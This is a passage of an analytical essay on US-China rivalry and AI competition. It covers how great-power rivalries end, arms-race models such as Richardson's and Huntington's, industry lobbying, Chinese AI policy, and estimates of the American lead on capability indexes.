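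Rising powers can also limit their own gains. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, European states that won territory sometimes let their rivals take some as well, a practice called compensation, which kept the balance of power from shifting far enough to provoke an attack. Powell's argument explains why this could work. It builds on Fearon's later work, which showed that when each concession changes the balance only slightly, the declining side keeps conceding and never finds it worthwhile to fight. War comes from large, quick shifts, such as the loss of a mountain pass that guards a whole border.

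### How rivalries end short of war

Rivalries usually outlast wars. Great-power rivalries since 1816 have lasted about 60 years on average, and only three have lasted a century, according to figures from Rasler, Thompson and Ganguly's *How Rivalries End* (2013) that Mazarr cites in an Engelsberg Ideas essay. Mazarr points out that a US-China rivalry dated from 1949 has already passed the average. If the rivalry began around 2010, the average would put its end around 2070. Neither start date gives much of a forecast, and counting from 1949 includes the 1970s and 1980s, when the US and China were working together against the Soviet Union.

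Antulio Echevarria's *Strategic Rivalries* (2026) uses the same book to classify 139 rivalries since 1815, including those of smaller countries. About 55% ended with both sides easing off. The other 45% ended when one side lost the capacity to compete, mostly through military defeat or political or economic collapse. Echevarria, who teaches at the US Army War College, concludes that the US rivalry with China is nearly as likely to end this way as not. He recommends "strategic preclusion", or closing off a rival's options, including in technology, before it can use them.

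That probably overstates the chance of such an ending between nuclear powers, which can't safely defeat each other the way earlier rivals did. Echevarria himself warns that a rival that loses its capacity too quickly might go to war. The worked example shows why, since successful preclusion is a large, rapid shift in power.

Mazarr's essay also summarises a RAND study that found seven ways relations between great-power rivals have improved. The examples in the table come from the study. The right-hand column adds a judgement on whether each route is open to two countries with nuclear weapons.

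| How the rivalry eased | Example | Open to two nuclear powers? |
|---|---|---|
| One side conquered and occupied the other | Second World War | No. The loser could destroy the victor first. |
| One side lost a major war but escaped occupation | Germany in the First World War | Hardly. The war would have to stay limited. |
| Political change or upheaval | Soviet Union | Yes. The Soviet Union was itself a nuclear power. |
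| A country broke apart | Ottoman and Austro-Hungarian empires | Yes, but somebody has to keep control of the weapons. |
| A country accepted a lower rank | The Netherlands | Yes. Britain has nuclear weapons and accepted one. |
| A country turned to a different threat | Britain and France, facing Germany | Yes. The United States and China did so in the 1970s. |
| A country decided that easing off served it better | Britain and the rising United States | Yes. China and the Soviet Union did so in the 1980s. |

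Mazarr thinks the United States and China are too large and too proud to accept a lower rank. His own endgame combines political change, a different threat and a decision that easing off is worthwhile. He suggests that the threat could be environmental or technological instead of a third country. Dangerous AI would be one such threat. But climate change has threatened both countries for decades without making them allies, and the shared threat that brought them together in the 1970s was the Soviet army.

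James Lacey, a historian at the US Marine Corps University, is less hopeful. The National Interest's *How Does Great Power Competition End?* summarises his survey of rivalries since ancient times, which lists four endings: one side wins peacefully, one side wins violently, the two unite against a third power, or both lose. The list does not include rivals simply settling. That is hard to reconcile with Echevarria's 55%, though many of Echevarria's rivals were small states, and great powers may find it harder to end a rivalry.

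A rivalry can also become stable without ending. In *Stabilizing Great-Power Rivalries*, Mazarr, Charap and colleagues (2021) looked for statistical patterns in two centuries of rivalries and found nothing that reliably predicted which would lead to war. Drawing on the wider literature, they describe a stable rivalry as one in which both sides accept a shared status quo and the relationship can return to balance after a shock. They count the rivalry between China and the Soviet Union (later Russia) as stable from 1989, twenty years after the two had fought on their border. RAND researchers have proposed that the US and Chinese governments each declare that they accept the other's nuclear deterrent.

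Even a stable rivalry costs money every year, and Powell shows that this expense can become a motive for war. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but that if it had to do so indefinitely, "the cost would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. He wondered whether the country had a duty to strike at the best moment. He did not strike, and his successors paid for deterrence for more than three decades.

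### Why the Cold War ended

Strategists keep going back to the end of the Cold War because it is the only case in which one nuclear superpower gave up a global rivalry with another. It surprised both observers and participants, as Ganguly, Rasler and Thompson (2013) recall in the first chapter of *How Rivalries End*.

One explanation for the Soviet concessions at the end of the Cold War is American pressure. If pressure produced them, they should have come when it was greatest or soon afterwards. American military spending rose steeply in the first half of the 1980s, and in 1983 the Soviet delegation walked out of arms talks in Geneva. The large concessions came later. Moscow agreed in 1987 to scrap its intermediate-range missiles, announced in 1988 that it would cut half a million troops, and in 1989 let the communist governments of eastern Europe fall. By then Ronald Reagan had been negotiating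 for several years. Supporters of this explanation can fairly reply that the pressure worked with a delay, by making the contest look unaffordable.

Economic decline fits the timing a little better. Soviet growth had been slowing since the 1970s, and the price of oil, the country's main export, collapsed in 1986. That explains why any Soviet leader would have wanted relief, but not the form the relief took. North Korea's economy did far worse in the 1990s, when a famine killed hundreds of thousands of people, and its government responded by building nuclear weapons.

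A change of leader explains more of how the Cold War ended. Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985 and gave up things that his predecessors had defended, although they had seen much the same economic reports. But the party's leaders had chosen a younger man partly because they knew the economy was stagnating.

The explanations work better together. Rasler and colleagues studied 32 attempts to calm rivalries, in places from Egypt and Israel to the two Koreas, and found a pattern in those that worked. A shock broke the habits of foreign policy, leaders changed their view of how threatening or competitive the adversary was, the adversary answered conciliatory signals in kind, and both sides kept up the effort. In the Soviet case, the economy provided the shock, Gorbachev brought the change of view, and Reagan and later George H. W. Bush answered his signals.

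The bargaining account does not by itself explain why the Soviet Union did not fight while it still could. Like the declining side in the worked example, it was a declining power facing a stronger rival. Nuclear weapons are probably the main reason it held back. They made war far more destructive than any gain from attacking could justify. They also limited how much the Soviet Union stood to lose by waiting, because a country with thousands of warheads can protect itself even when its economy is failing. Gorbachev could give up an empire without expecting anyone to invade Russia. A technology that let one side disarm the other would remove that reassurance.

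The peace did not last. Mazarr, Charap and colleagues describe a new rivalry between the United States and Russia after 1991, so the continued effort that Rasler and colleagues found in successful cases was missing on one side or both. Beijing has also studied the Soviet collapse, and soon after Xi became party leader in 2012, he reportedly told officials that the Soviet party fell because its convictions wavered and nobody stood up to resist. A Chinese leader who believes that is less likely to make Gorbachev's choices, even if China's economy gives him similar reasons to.

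## Why competition in AI has no natural finish

Most arms races have ended, some quickly. In *Arms Races* (1958), the political scientist Samuel Huntington listed 13 since 1840, and only the US-Soviet race was still running. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted his essay in 1987, its editors sorted the other 12 by outcome. Five led to war after about five years on average, three stopped with an arms agreement after about ten, and four petered out after about twenty.

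Competition in AI may outlast most arms races. Washington and Beijing have no shared goal that would mark the end, and no reliable way to see who is ahead. Unlike spending on battleships, AI spending also brings in revenue, and some of the companies involved benefit from the rivalry.

### No agreed finish line

Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, and Jim Mitre of RAND see several contests where American politicians usually see one. According to Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, the two countries are in five races at once:

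1. To innovate, which includes reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could outthink the smartest people.
2. To put AI to use in the armed forces and intelligence agencies.
3. To put AI to use across the economy without causing mass unemployment.
4. To supply the chips, data centres and technical standards that the rest of the world relies on.
5. To the bottom, as each country cuts corners on safety to keep up. Both would do better to stay out of this one.

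They give the United States a narrow lead in the first race and think its position in the others is shakier. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Kahl expects an "asymmetric" result, in which American firms keep the most advanced services while Chinese firms spread cheaper models and put AI into machines and factories. Each government would then be protecting a lead in one area and trying to catch up in another, so neither would have much reason to stop competing.

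Only the fourth race has anything like a score, which is market share. David Sacks, as Trump's AI adviser, said the United States would be winning if 80% of the world used American technology. But market share can be lost. Nokia sold roughly 40% of the world's mobile phones in 2007 and had left the business by 2014.

Whether there is a finish line depends on how the technology develops. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who built AI systems for the US government, describe eight possible worlds. The worlds differ in whether AI reaches superintelligence or levels off for a long time, whether rivals can easily copy a breakthrough, and whether China is really racing for the frontier. The last column of the table is a judgement based on their descriptions.

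| Superintelligence? | Catching up | China racing? | Could the contest end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Hard | Yes | Perhaps. The first country there might keep its lead for good. |
| Yes | Hard | No | Perhaps, but China would probably start racing once the United States got there. |
| Yes | Easy | Yes | No. Every breakthrough spreads. |
| Yes | Easy | No | No. The American lead would be brief. |
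| No | Hard | Yes | No. Both countries keep spending on research for small gains. |
| No | Hard | No | Partly. China leaves the frontier to the United States and competes on applications. |
| No | Easy | Yes | No. The contest is over who spreads their products faster. |
| No | Easy | No | No, but it would resemble ordinary commercial rivalry. |

A decisive finish needs a superintelligence that is hard to copy. Chinese models now arrive within months of American ones, which suggests that catching up is fairly easy. That could change. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect AI to take over AI research, so that progress compounds and a small lead grows until nobody can close it.

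The writer Dan Wang doubts that building superintelligence first would settle the competition. In a letter quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, he predicts that Chinese labs would follow an American superintelligence closely, just as the Soviet Union followed the American bomb. The institute's Sam Roggeveen answers that being first did matter during the Second World War, which would have gone differently if Germany or Japan had built the bomb before the United States. But that race had a deadline because the war would end, and the United States and China face no such deadline.

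The two governments could make the finish line less of a problem by agreeing on Sullivan and Feldman's three questions, depending on the answers. If both decided that AI was levelling off and easy to copy, the frontier would lose much of its strategic value and they could leave it to companies. It would be worse if both believed that superintelligence was close and that latecomers could never catch up. They would then have a finish line, and the one falling behind would have a motive to attack before the other crossed it.

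### No battle to show who is stronger

Governments learn how strong they are from wars, because the results of battles are hard to fake. AI competition has no equivalent test. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI, unlike planes and missiles, "escapes easy counting", and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments can therefore look at the same models and reach different conclusions about the balance of power.

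Labs also keep their most capable models private for a time. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. The usual estimate of the American lead, about six months, compares public models, and the delay before release can be as long as that lead. Neither government can be sure what the other country's labs are running internally.

Even for public models, a benchmark stops being useful for ranking once the top models score about the same. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 answered about 44% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. By the end of 2024 the best American models and China's DeepSeek-V3 all scored just under 90%, within two points of each other, and some of the remaining wrong answers were due to errors in the exam itself. A harder replacement may rank the models differently. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark*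 noted in 2025 that nobody could say with confidence which of two models was smarter, partly because people do not agree on what they want the models to do.

A country can weaken itself by proving its strength, as Japan would have done in 1904. A country that revealed its best method of breaking into power grids would help its rival block that method. Rendall and colleagues add that a government might enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had already broken into its networks.

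Misjudgement was common even when military strength was easy to count. Huntington reports that in 1914 the Germans believed the French army had 121,000 more men than theirs, while the French believed the German army had 134,000 more than theirs. The two sides agreed on the size of other countries' armies. In 1909 Britain ordered four extra battleships because it wrongly suspected Germany of building in secret. Military staffs had an interest in overstating the enemy's strength, and AI companies that want government support have a similar interest.

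Independent testing would help by giving both governments results that the companies did not produce themselves, as AISI, a British institute, did when it compared Chinese and American models at hacking. Testing models before release would help more, although labs have obvious reasons to keep those from a foreign government. Better information can also intensify a race. Huntington treats information as a precondition for a race, because a government can match only the forces it knows about. If tests precisely measured a six-month American lead, Beijing would know exactly how much it had to make up.

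### Action and reaction

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began writing equations for the causes of war while he served with an ambulance unit in the First World War. His best-known model has two countries with arms levels *x* and *y*, each changing over time in response to the other:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The terms *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. The drag terms, *a* and *b*, represent the cost and fatigue of maintaining each country's own arms. The grievance terms, *g* and *h*, represent the arms each would add even if its rival had none. When both grievances are positive, arms levels settle only if *ab* is greater than *kl*, meaning that drag outweighs reaction.

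If *k* = *l* = 0.5, *a* = *b* = 1 and *g* = *h* = 1, and both countries have reached an arms level of 2, each adds 1 in reaction to its rival and 1 from grievance, and loses 2 to drag, so neither level changes. Two countries that start with no arms climb towards 2 and level off there.

If *k* and *l* rise to 1.2, there is no positive level at which the two countries stop. At a level of 2, each country adds 2.4 in reaction and 1 from grievance and loses 2, a net increase of 1.4. At a level of 10, it adds 12 in reaction and 1 from grievance and loses 10, a net increase of 3. Starting from zero, with time measured in years, each country reaches about 9 after five years, 32 after ten and 268 after twenty.

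An arms race can severely strain a country's economy. Argentina and Chile armed against each other in the 1890s over a disputed border. In 1901, according to Huntington, Chile's president told the American minister that the burden was beyond his country's capacity and that it had to use its weapons or cut them back. The two countries limited their navies by treaty the next year.

AI may have weaker drag than battleships, because data centres earn money. In the first case, both countries settle at 2. If sales of AI covered three-tenths of the burden, *a* and *b* would fall to 0.7 and the countries would settle at 5. If sales covered half of it, *a* and *b* would fall to 0.5, the same as *k* and *l*, and the countries would never settle. The race would run away because it had become cheaper, even though neither government had become more hostile or more frightened.

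It is hard to say how far this has happened. American companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and investors have borne much of the cost that taxpayers would bear in an ordinary arms race. But investors can change their minds faster than governments. Sullivan and Feldman expect private money to dry up if rivals can easily copy new models, since developers could not recover their costs. They also warn that investors may declare a bubble before AI reaches its potential. Electricity shortages would also be a drag, and revenue would do little to relieve them in the short run.

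Richardson's model has some evidence behind it, but less than its fame suggests. The Florida State University lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* reproduce his test on the two alliances that fought the First World War. Their combined defence budgets rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913, and the rate of increase grew with the total, almost exactly as the equations predict. But the test has only four data points. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) reviews later research and finds limited evidence for stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan fitted them better than most pairs from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both countries tested nuclear weapons.

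Smith also notes that two countries' spending can grow together because of pressures inside each of them, without either reacting to the other. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers. If OpenAI is mostly trying to beat Anthropic and Google, American spending would continue even if China gave up.

The dispute over chips shows clearer signs of each side reacting to the other. After the American controls of October 2022, Nvidia designed the H800, a chip it could still legally sell in China. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how DeepSeek used H800s to build its V3 and R1 models, and got more out of the chips through efficient design. The United States had tightened the rules by then, and R1's success in January 2025 gave both supporters and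 critics of controls a reason to press their case harder.

Weaker reactions or stronger drag would slow a race of this kind, and so would goodwill, which makes the grievance terms negative. Richardson counted trade between rivals as a form of goodwill. But goodwill has limits when reactions are strong. In the second case above, if *g* and *h* fell from 1 to −1, a level of 5 would become a tipping point. Two countries below it would disarm, but two countries above it would keep arming unless they first cut to below 5.

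### Quantity and quality

Huntington separates races in quantity, in which each side builds more of the same weapons, from races in quality, in which each side replaces its weapons with better ones. A race in quantity tends to produce a clear winner, because the richer or more determined country pulls ahead and rarely loses its lead. It also takes money and men from civilian life until the public wants it to end, by agreement or by war.

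An arms race in quality partly starts over with each major innovation. Britain and France had such a race in the 1850s and 1860s. France could not match the number of British warships, so it moved to steam and then to iron-armoured ships. In May 1861 it had 15 ironclads built or under construction, and Britain had seven. By 1866 Britain was ahead again, 19 to 13. Each new kind of ship wiped out part of the old advantage, which is why Huntington wrote that with rapid innovation "arms races are always beginning, never ending".

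He did not think this was bad. Rivals who innovate at about the same pace stay roughly equal, and he believed equality made war less likely. Such races can also be cheap, since new weapons replace old ones. British naval spending fell from £12.8 million in 1859 to less than £11 million in 1867, while ironclads were replacing wooden ships.

AI models fit Huntington's pattern of a race in quality well. Each generation erases nearly all the advantage gained from the last, and a weaker competitor can gain by finding a new method, as DeepSeek did. Compute looks more like a race in quantity, and there the United States is far ahead. The contest could end as Britain's naval races did, with the challenger giving up, if that lead decided it. The next advance in efficiency might make the lead less valuable, but it would also help whoever had the most chips. Compute is also expensive, whereas low expense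 helped make Huntington's races in quality easy to tolerate.

His reasoning assumes that no breakthrough gives a lasting lead. He wrote that fear of a decisive breakthrough had almost no basis in recent experience, and noted that the Soviet hydrogen bomb came only ten months after the American one. The dominance doctrine rejects this assumption for AI. If AI could speed up its own development enough, the winner of one sprint would start the next one further ahead.

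*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that most scholars do not regard AI competition as an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology with many uses. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) summarises the similar view of Paul Scharre, a military technology analyst, who argues that military spending on AI is growing far too slowly for an arms race. He sees an ordinary security dilemma, in which steps that one country takes for its own safety make the other feel less safe. If they are right, Huntington's three endings may be the wrong ones to look for, since countries also competed to electrify and none of them ever finished.

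### Who gains from the race

The companies that build AI have often used the rivalry with China to get what they want from Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the argument to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against a Californian bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission on Trump's AI action plan mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

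Companies have drawn opposite policy conclusions from the US-China rivalry, and each conclusion suits the company that holds it. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls so that China cannot build powerful AI first, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Sullivan and Feldman describe export controls as an implicit subsidy to American AI firms, because the controls steer investment towards those firms and hold back their strongest competitors. Controls also protect Huawei, whose customers in China might otherwise buy from Nvidia.

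Competition with China is only one of the AI industry's arguments against regulation. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* describes research in which the industry's dominant claims were that rules stifle innovation and amount to red tape. Companies would presumably resist regulation even without a Chinese rival.

Many people who make the China argument believe it. Transformer accepts that some are "true believers with legitimate concerns". Several officials who shaped the 2022 chip controls came from research institutes, and one of them, Jason Matheny, had studied threats to human survival at Oxford. Some of the institutes share a funder with the industry's critics. Transformer's main funder, a foundation then called Open Philanthropy, also financed two of the groups that Transformer credits with influencing Biden's policy. None of this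 shows whether the argument is true, since self-interested people can be right.

Sincere fear of China may make the race harder to stop. A company that talks about China only to win contracts might drop the subject if it could earn as much another way, but someone who thinks a Chinese lead would end American democracy will not. Commercial support for the race could weaken, however, because companies' interests conflict. Nvidia would gain from calmer relations and larger sales to China, and American firms that prefer cheap Chinese models would benefit from calmer relations too. If these companies lobbied as hard as the frontier labs, there would be more political support for ending the race.

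### Whether China is racing

China's published plans give little support to the assumption, behind much of the American argument, that Beijing is trying to reach AGI first. Transformer points out that the AI Plus policy does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The government also has not pooled the country's scarce compute in one project, which a serious state-led attempt at AGI would probably require. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

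Chinese companies have more ambitious goals than those in these plans. The head of Alibaba has called AGI the company's primary objective, and the leaders of DeepSeek and Zhipu AI have similar aims. But these companies have much less money than their US rivals. Zhipu had raised around $2 billion, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Some prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models lead to AGI, and think an AI must first be able to act in the physical world.

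The evidence fits a government that is not racing and companies that race as far as their chips and capital allow. It does not show what Beijing would do with more chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting on AGI would make little sense for Chinese labs while they lack chips and capital. If scarcity is the main reason for China's restraint, easing it could end that restraint. If Beijing cares more about factories and an ageing workforce, extra chips would go mostly toward those priorities.

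American behaviour also affects whether China races. In July 2025, a few days before an AI conference in Shanghai, the White House published an AI action plan that opens by declaring a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America heard a Chinese participant at the conference complain that the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. Sullivan and Feldman, who take seriously the possibility that China is not racing, expect that it would change course "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence. A finish line that seemed real to Washington would therefore probably bring China into the race.

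## A durable lead

The United States already has a lead in AI, so the argument is about lengthening it and keeping it. For a lead to end the competition, or at least calm it, four things would have to follow from one another:

1. American companies have much more compute than Chinese ones, partly because of export controls.
2. They use the compute to build better models.
3. American businesses, armed forces and intelligence agencies put those models to use before China has anything as good.
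4. China stops competing at the frontier, or goes on competing but can no longer threaten the United States.

The United States has more compute than China, and its models are a few months ahead. It is debatable whether a lead of a few months matters militarily, and advocates of a US lead say least about how China would come to give up. Giving up on one technology also need not end a rivalry. Around 1970 the Soviet Union dropped its own main line of large computers and began copying IBM's. It stayed years behind, but the Cold War went on for two more decades.

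### Anthropic's case for 12 to 24 months

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for a durable American lead by describing two possible worlds in 2028. In one, Washington has closed the gaps in its controls, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, with the lead growing. In the other, Washington has left the gaps open, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Chinese firms sell them cheaply around the world, and China's army uses them for hacking.

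The argument starts from compute, which labs need to train models, serve customers and run the experiments that produce better methods. More compute should bring better methods as well as bigger models, and the advantage should compound as models take over more of the research. Epoch AI estimates that the US has 72% of AI compute and China 10%, a ratio of about seven to one. Anthropic cites an estimate from a study that the ratio would be about 11 to one if Washington tightened its controls.

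Anthropic describes a contest with no finish line and does not expect China to surrender. It values the lead because democracies would have time to set rules for powerful AI, labs would feel less pressure to skip safety tests, and Washington would have more to bargain with. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* similarly favors extending the lead to gain leverage and time to manage risks. A lead of this kind is a means to some other arrangement, so its value depends on that arrangement.

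Anthropic also has a commercial interest in a crackdown on copying, because it would protect the company's main product. Tighter rules would cost Anthropic little, since it does not sell to Chinese-owned companies.

### Ding's objections

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter, ChinAI. He first objects to the timetable. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and the company now writes of 2028. Ding has been hearing since 2017 that such AI is two years away. This is his weakest objection, because progress has sped up. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose by 6 points a year until September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering,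 appeared, and it has risen by 14 points a year since.

Ding is more persuasive on adoption. Anthropic claims that a government could put a new military capability into the field "in weeks, not years". Ding has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies and found that they spread slowly through economies and armies. Electricity took decades to change warfare, and it did so more through communications, transport and logistics than through new weapons. He also doubts that China would adopt AI faster than the United States, since Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate.

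If Ding is right, a 12-month lead in models is worth little to an army that takes five years to absorb a new tool. Both armies would still be learning to use the old models when China's new ones arrived, and the army that learned faster would have the advantage. If Anthropic is right that adoption takes weeks, 12 months is a long time. Hacking software probably spreads in weeks, because a hacker can start using a new model on the day of its release. Drones, logistics and command systems will take longer.

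The timetable also affects whether controls are worthwhile. Ding warns that they push China to build its own advanced chips and supply chains that Washington cannot reach. That hardly matters over two years but could matter a great deal over ten. He also points out that tighter controls will hinder the cooperation on AI safety that Anthropic says it wants.

### What first place would leave unsettled

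Steven Adler, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, argues that building powerful AI first, even safely, would not be enough to keep the United States safe. If China later built an AI that could disrupt the command system for American nuclear weapons, the United States would be in danger even if that AI worked only a small percentage of the time. Having a more reliable system of the same kind would not remove the danger.

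Adler concludes that, besides a lead, a good outcome might need containment, meaning that China never builds certain kinds of AI, and for China to "verifiably" yield, so that Washington can be confident it has stopped trying. Otherwise China could overtake the United States later, or lose control of a system it was rushing to finish. Beijing has the same interest in containing the United States. Adler adds that researchers have barely studied how one country could confirm that another is not building advanced AI, and that China might yield only to a dominant lead.

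His argument implies that a lead only gives a country time to act. If an ability becomes dangerous at a fixed level, a rival that is 12 months behind gets it 12 months later, and the leader can use that year to repair its networks or negotiate.

### Turning points into months

Estimates of the lead depend heavily on how one measures it. Epoch AI's index treats every model as having one general level of ability, *C*, and every benchmark as having a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*. The model's expected score on a benchmark is

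1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A high slope means the benchmark sharply separates models of similar ability. Epoch AI finds the values that best fit all the models' scores on all the benchmarks, and the model's ability, *C*, becomes its score on the index. The scale has no ceiling, so points can be converted into time. At Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year, a 12-month lead equals 14 points and a 24-month lead equals 28 points.

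Epoch AI's scores, as they stood in September 2026, show a gap that has grown and shrunk:

| Month | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | o1, 142.7 | DeepSeek-R1, 139.7 | 3.0 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 155.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2, 146.5 | 8.6 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | Kimi K3, 157.3 | 5.2 |

Kimi K3, made by the Beijing company Moonshot, has the highest Chinese score in these data. At 14 points a year, its gap of 5.2 points equals 4.4 months. American models passed K3's level between early February, when GPT-5.3 Codex scored slightly lower, and early March, when GPT-5.4 Pro scored slightly higher, which puts K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The scores are uncertain by a few points each way, so the true gap could be close to zero or roughly twice as large.

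These figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01, also estimates how long China will need to match the best American model. Its estimate is about nine months from April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, with a range of roughly six and a half to twelve and a half months.

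Small differences in speed decide whether a lead lasts. If the leader gains 14 points a year and the follower gains 18, the follower closes a 10-point gap in two and a half years. If the speeds are reversed, the gap doubles to 20 points in the same time.

By the same arithmetic, Anthropic's range is ambitious. If American models keep gaining 14 points a year, Washington would have to hold Chinese progress to 9.5 points a year to turn a 5-point lead in mid-2026 into a 12-month lead by mid-2028. That is about a fifth less than the roughly 12 points a year gained between DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3, a cut that tighter controls might achieve. A 24-month lead is much harder. At the end of 2028, Chinese labs would have only just matched the American models of late 2026, but on Epoch AI's count they were never more than 14 months behind from 2023 to 2025.

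The best American models have improved since the September data. In November Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, up 11.5 points from the best score in June, a rise at about twice the old pace. That is almost 17 points above Kimi K3, or 14 months of progress at 14 points a year. But Moonshot released a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October, so this comparison overstates the American lead. In AISI's hacking test K3.1 Pro was about four months behind.

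The gap differs on other indexes. In October, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, scored K3.1 Pro at 55 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). By December, K3.1 Pro scored only 46 or 47 on the same company's index, 11 to 12 points behind the leaders, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The drop suggests that the company had changed its tests. In July, scaling01 projected from past trends that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis's index but would never catch up on Epoch AI's.

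Percentages are an even worse measure of the lead. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October. Neither figure can be converted into months, because on a test with a maximum score the last few points can take longer to gain than all the others.

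### Why a large advantage in compute buys a short lead

With seven times as much compute as China, one might expect the United States to lead by more than five months. How much more depends on how fast the compute needed for a given result falls. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that AI developers' methods become about six times as efficient each year, so a given result needs a sixth of the compute it needed a year earlier. A follower with the same methods and one-seventh of the compute would then lag by ln 7/ln 6 years, or about 13 months. With one-eleventh of the compute, it would lag by about 16 months. To hold a 24-month lead by compute alone, the United States would need 36 times as much as China.

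This rough calculation assumes that both countries devote the same share of their compute to their best model and learn new methods at the same time. Still, 13 months is near the bottom of Anthropic's range, so the company's hopes are not absurd. The actual lag is about five months, which is what one would expect if Chinese labs had half as much compute as American ones. Several things help explain why it is shorter than 13 months.

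Chinese labs use more compute than China's own chipmakers and legal imports provide. Anthropic cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted American chips in data centres in Southeast Asia. American law allowed this because it covered chip sales but not remote access. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

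In distillation, a lab sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which saves it much of the work of finding out what good answers look like. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts. How much it helps them is unclear. In November 2026 Reuters quoted an American official who said Washington regards distillation as the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. scaling01 looked for a sudden jump in the speed of Chinese progress and found that China began to progress faster than the United States between August and October 2025. But catching up is easier than leading, and Chinese labs may have trained harder for popular tests.

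Distillation probably cannot give China the lead. A lab can use it to come close to another lab's model, but needs its own methods to surpass that model. Distillation does make the American lead hard to lengthen, because competitors can learn from every model an American company sells. The company could keep its best models to itself, but it would lose the revenue that pays for the next ones.

OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024 and kept its training method secret. Four months later DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, and published a detailed account of how it was trained. Other labs, including American ones, could then use the method.

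Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI found that the best of these have trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January 2026. On hacking tasks, AISI measured a gap of four to seven months this year, down from six to ten through most of 2025, as Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465*. The strongest open models are mostly Chinese, so they do not explain how China caught up. But they make it harder for the US to turn better models into wider use, because customers who can cheaply run a model only a few months behind have less reason to pay for the best American ones.

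In 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with taking more than 500 confidential files on the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working for Chinese companies. Stealing a finished model would do more immediate damage because the thief would catch up at once. The leader could rebuild its lead with its next model, unless the thief had also stolen the method for building it.

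Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Running at 40% of peak speed, 30,000 of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips could perform that many operations in a little over three months. China's largest companies can probably train models at that scale. Kaplan still considers compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because labs need it to discover methods. This reasoning supports Anthropic's case for controls only as long as the methods stay secret.

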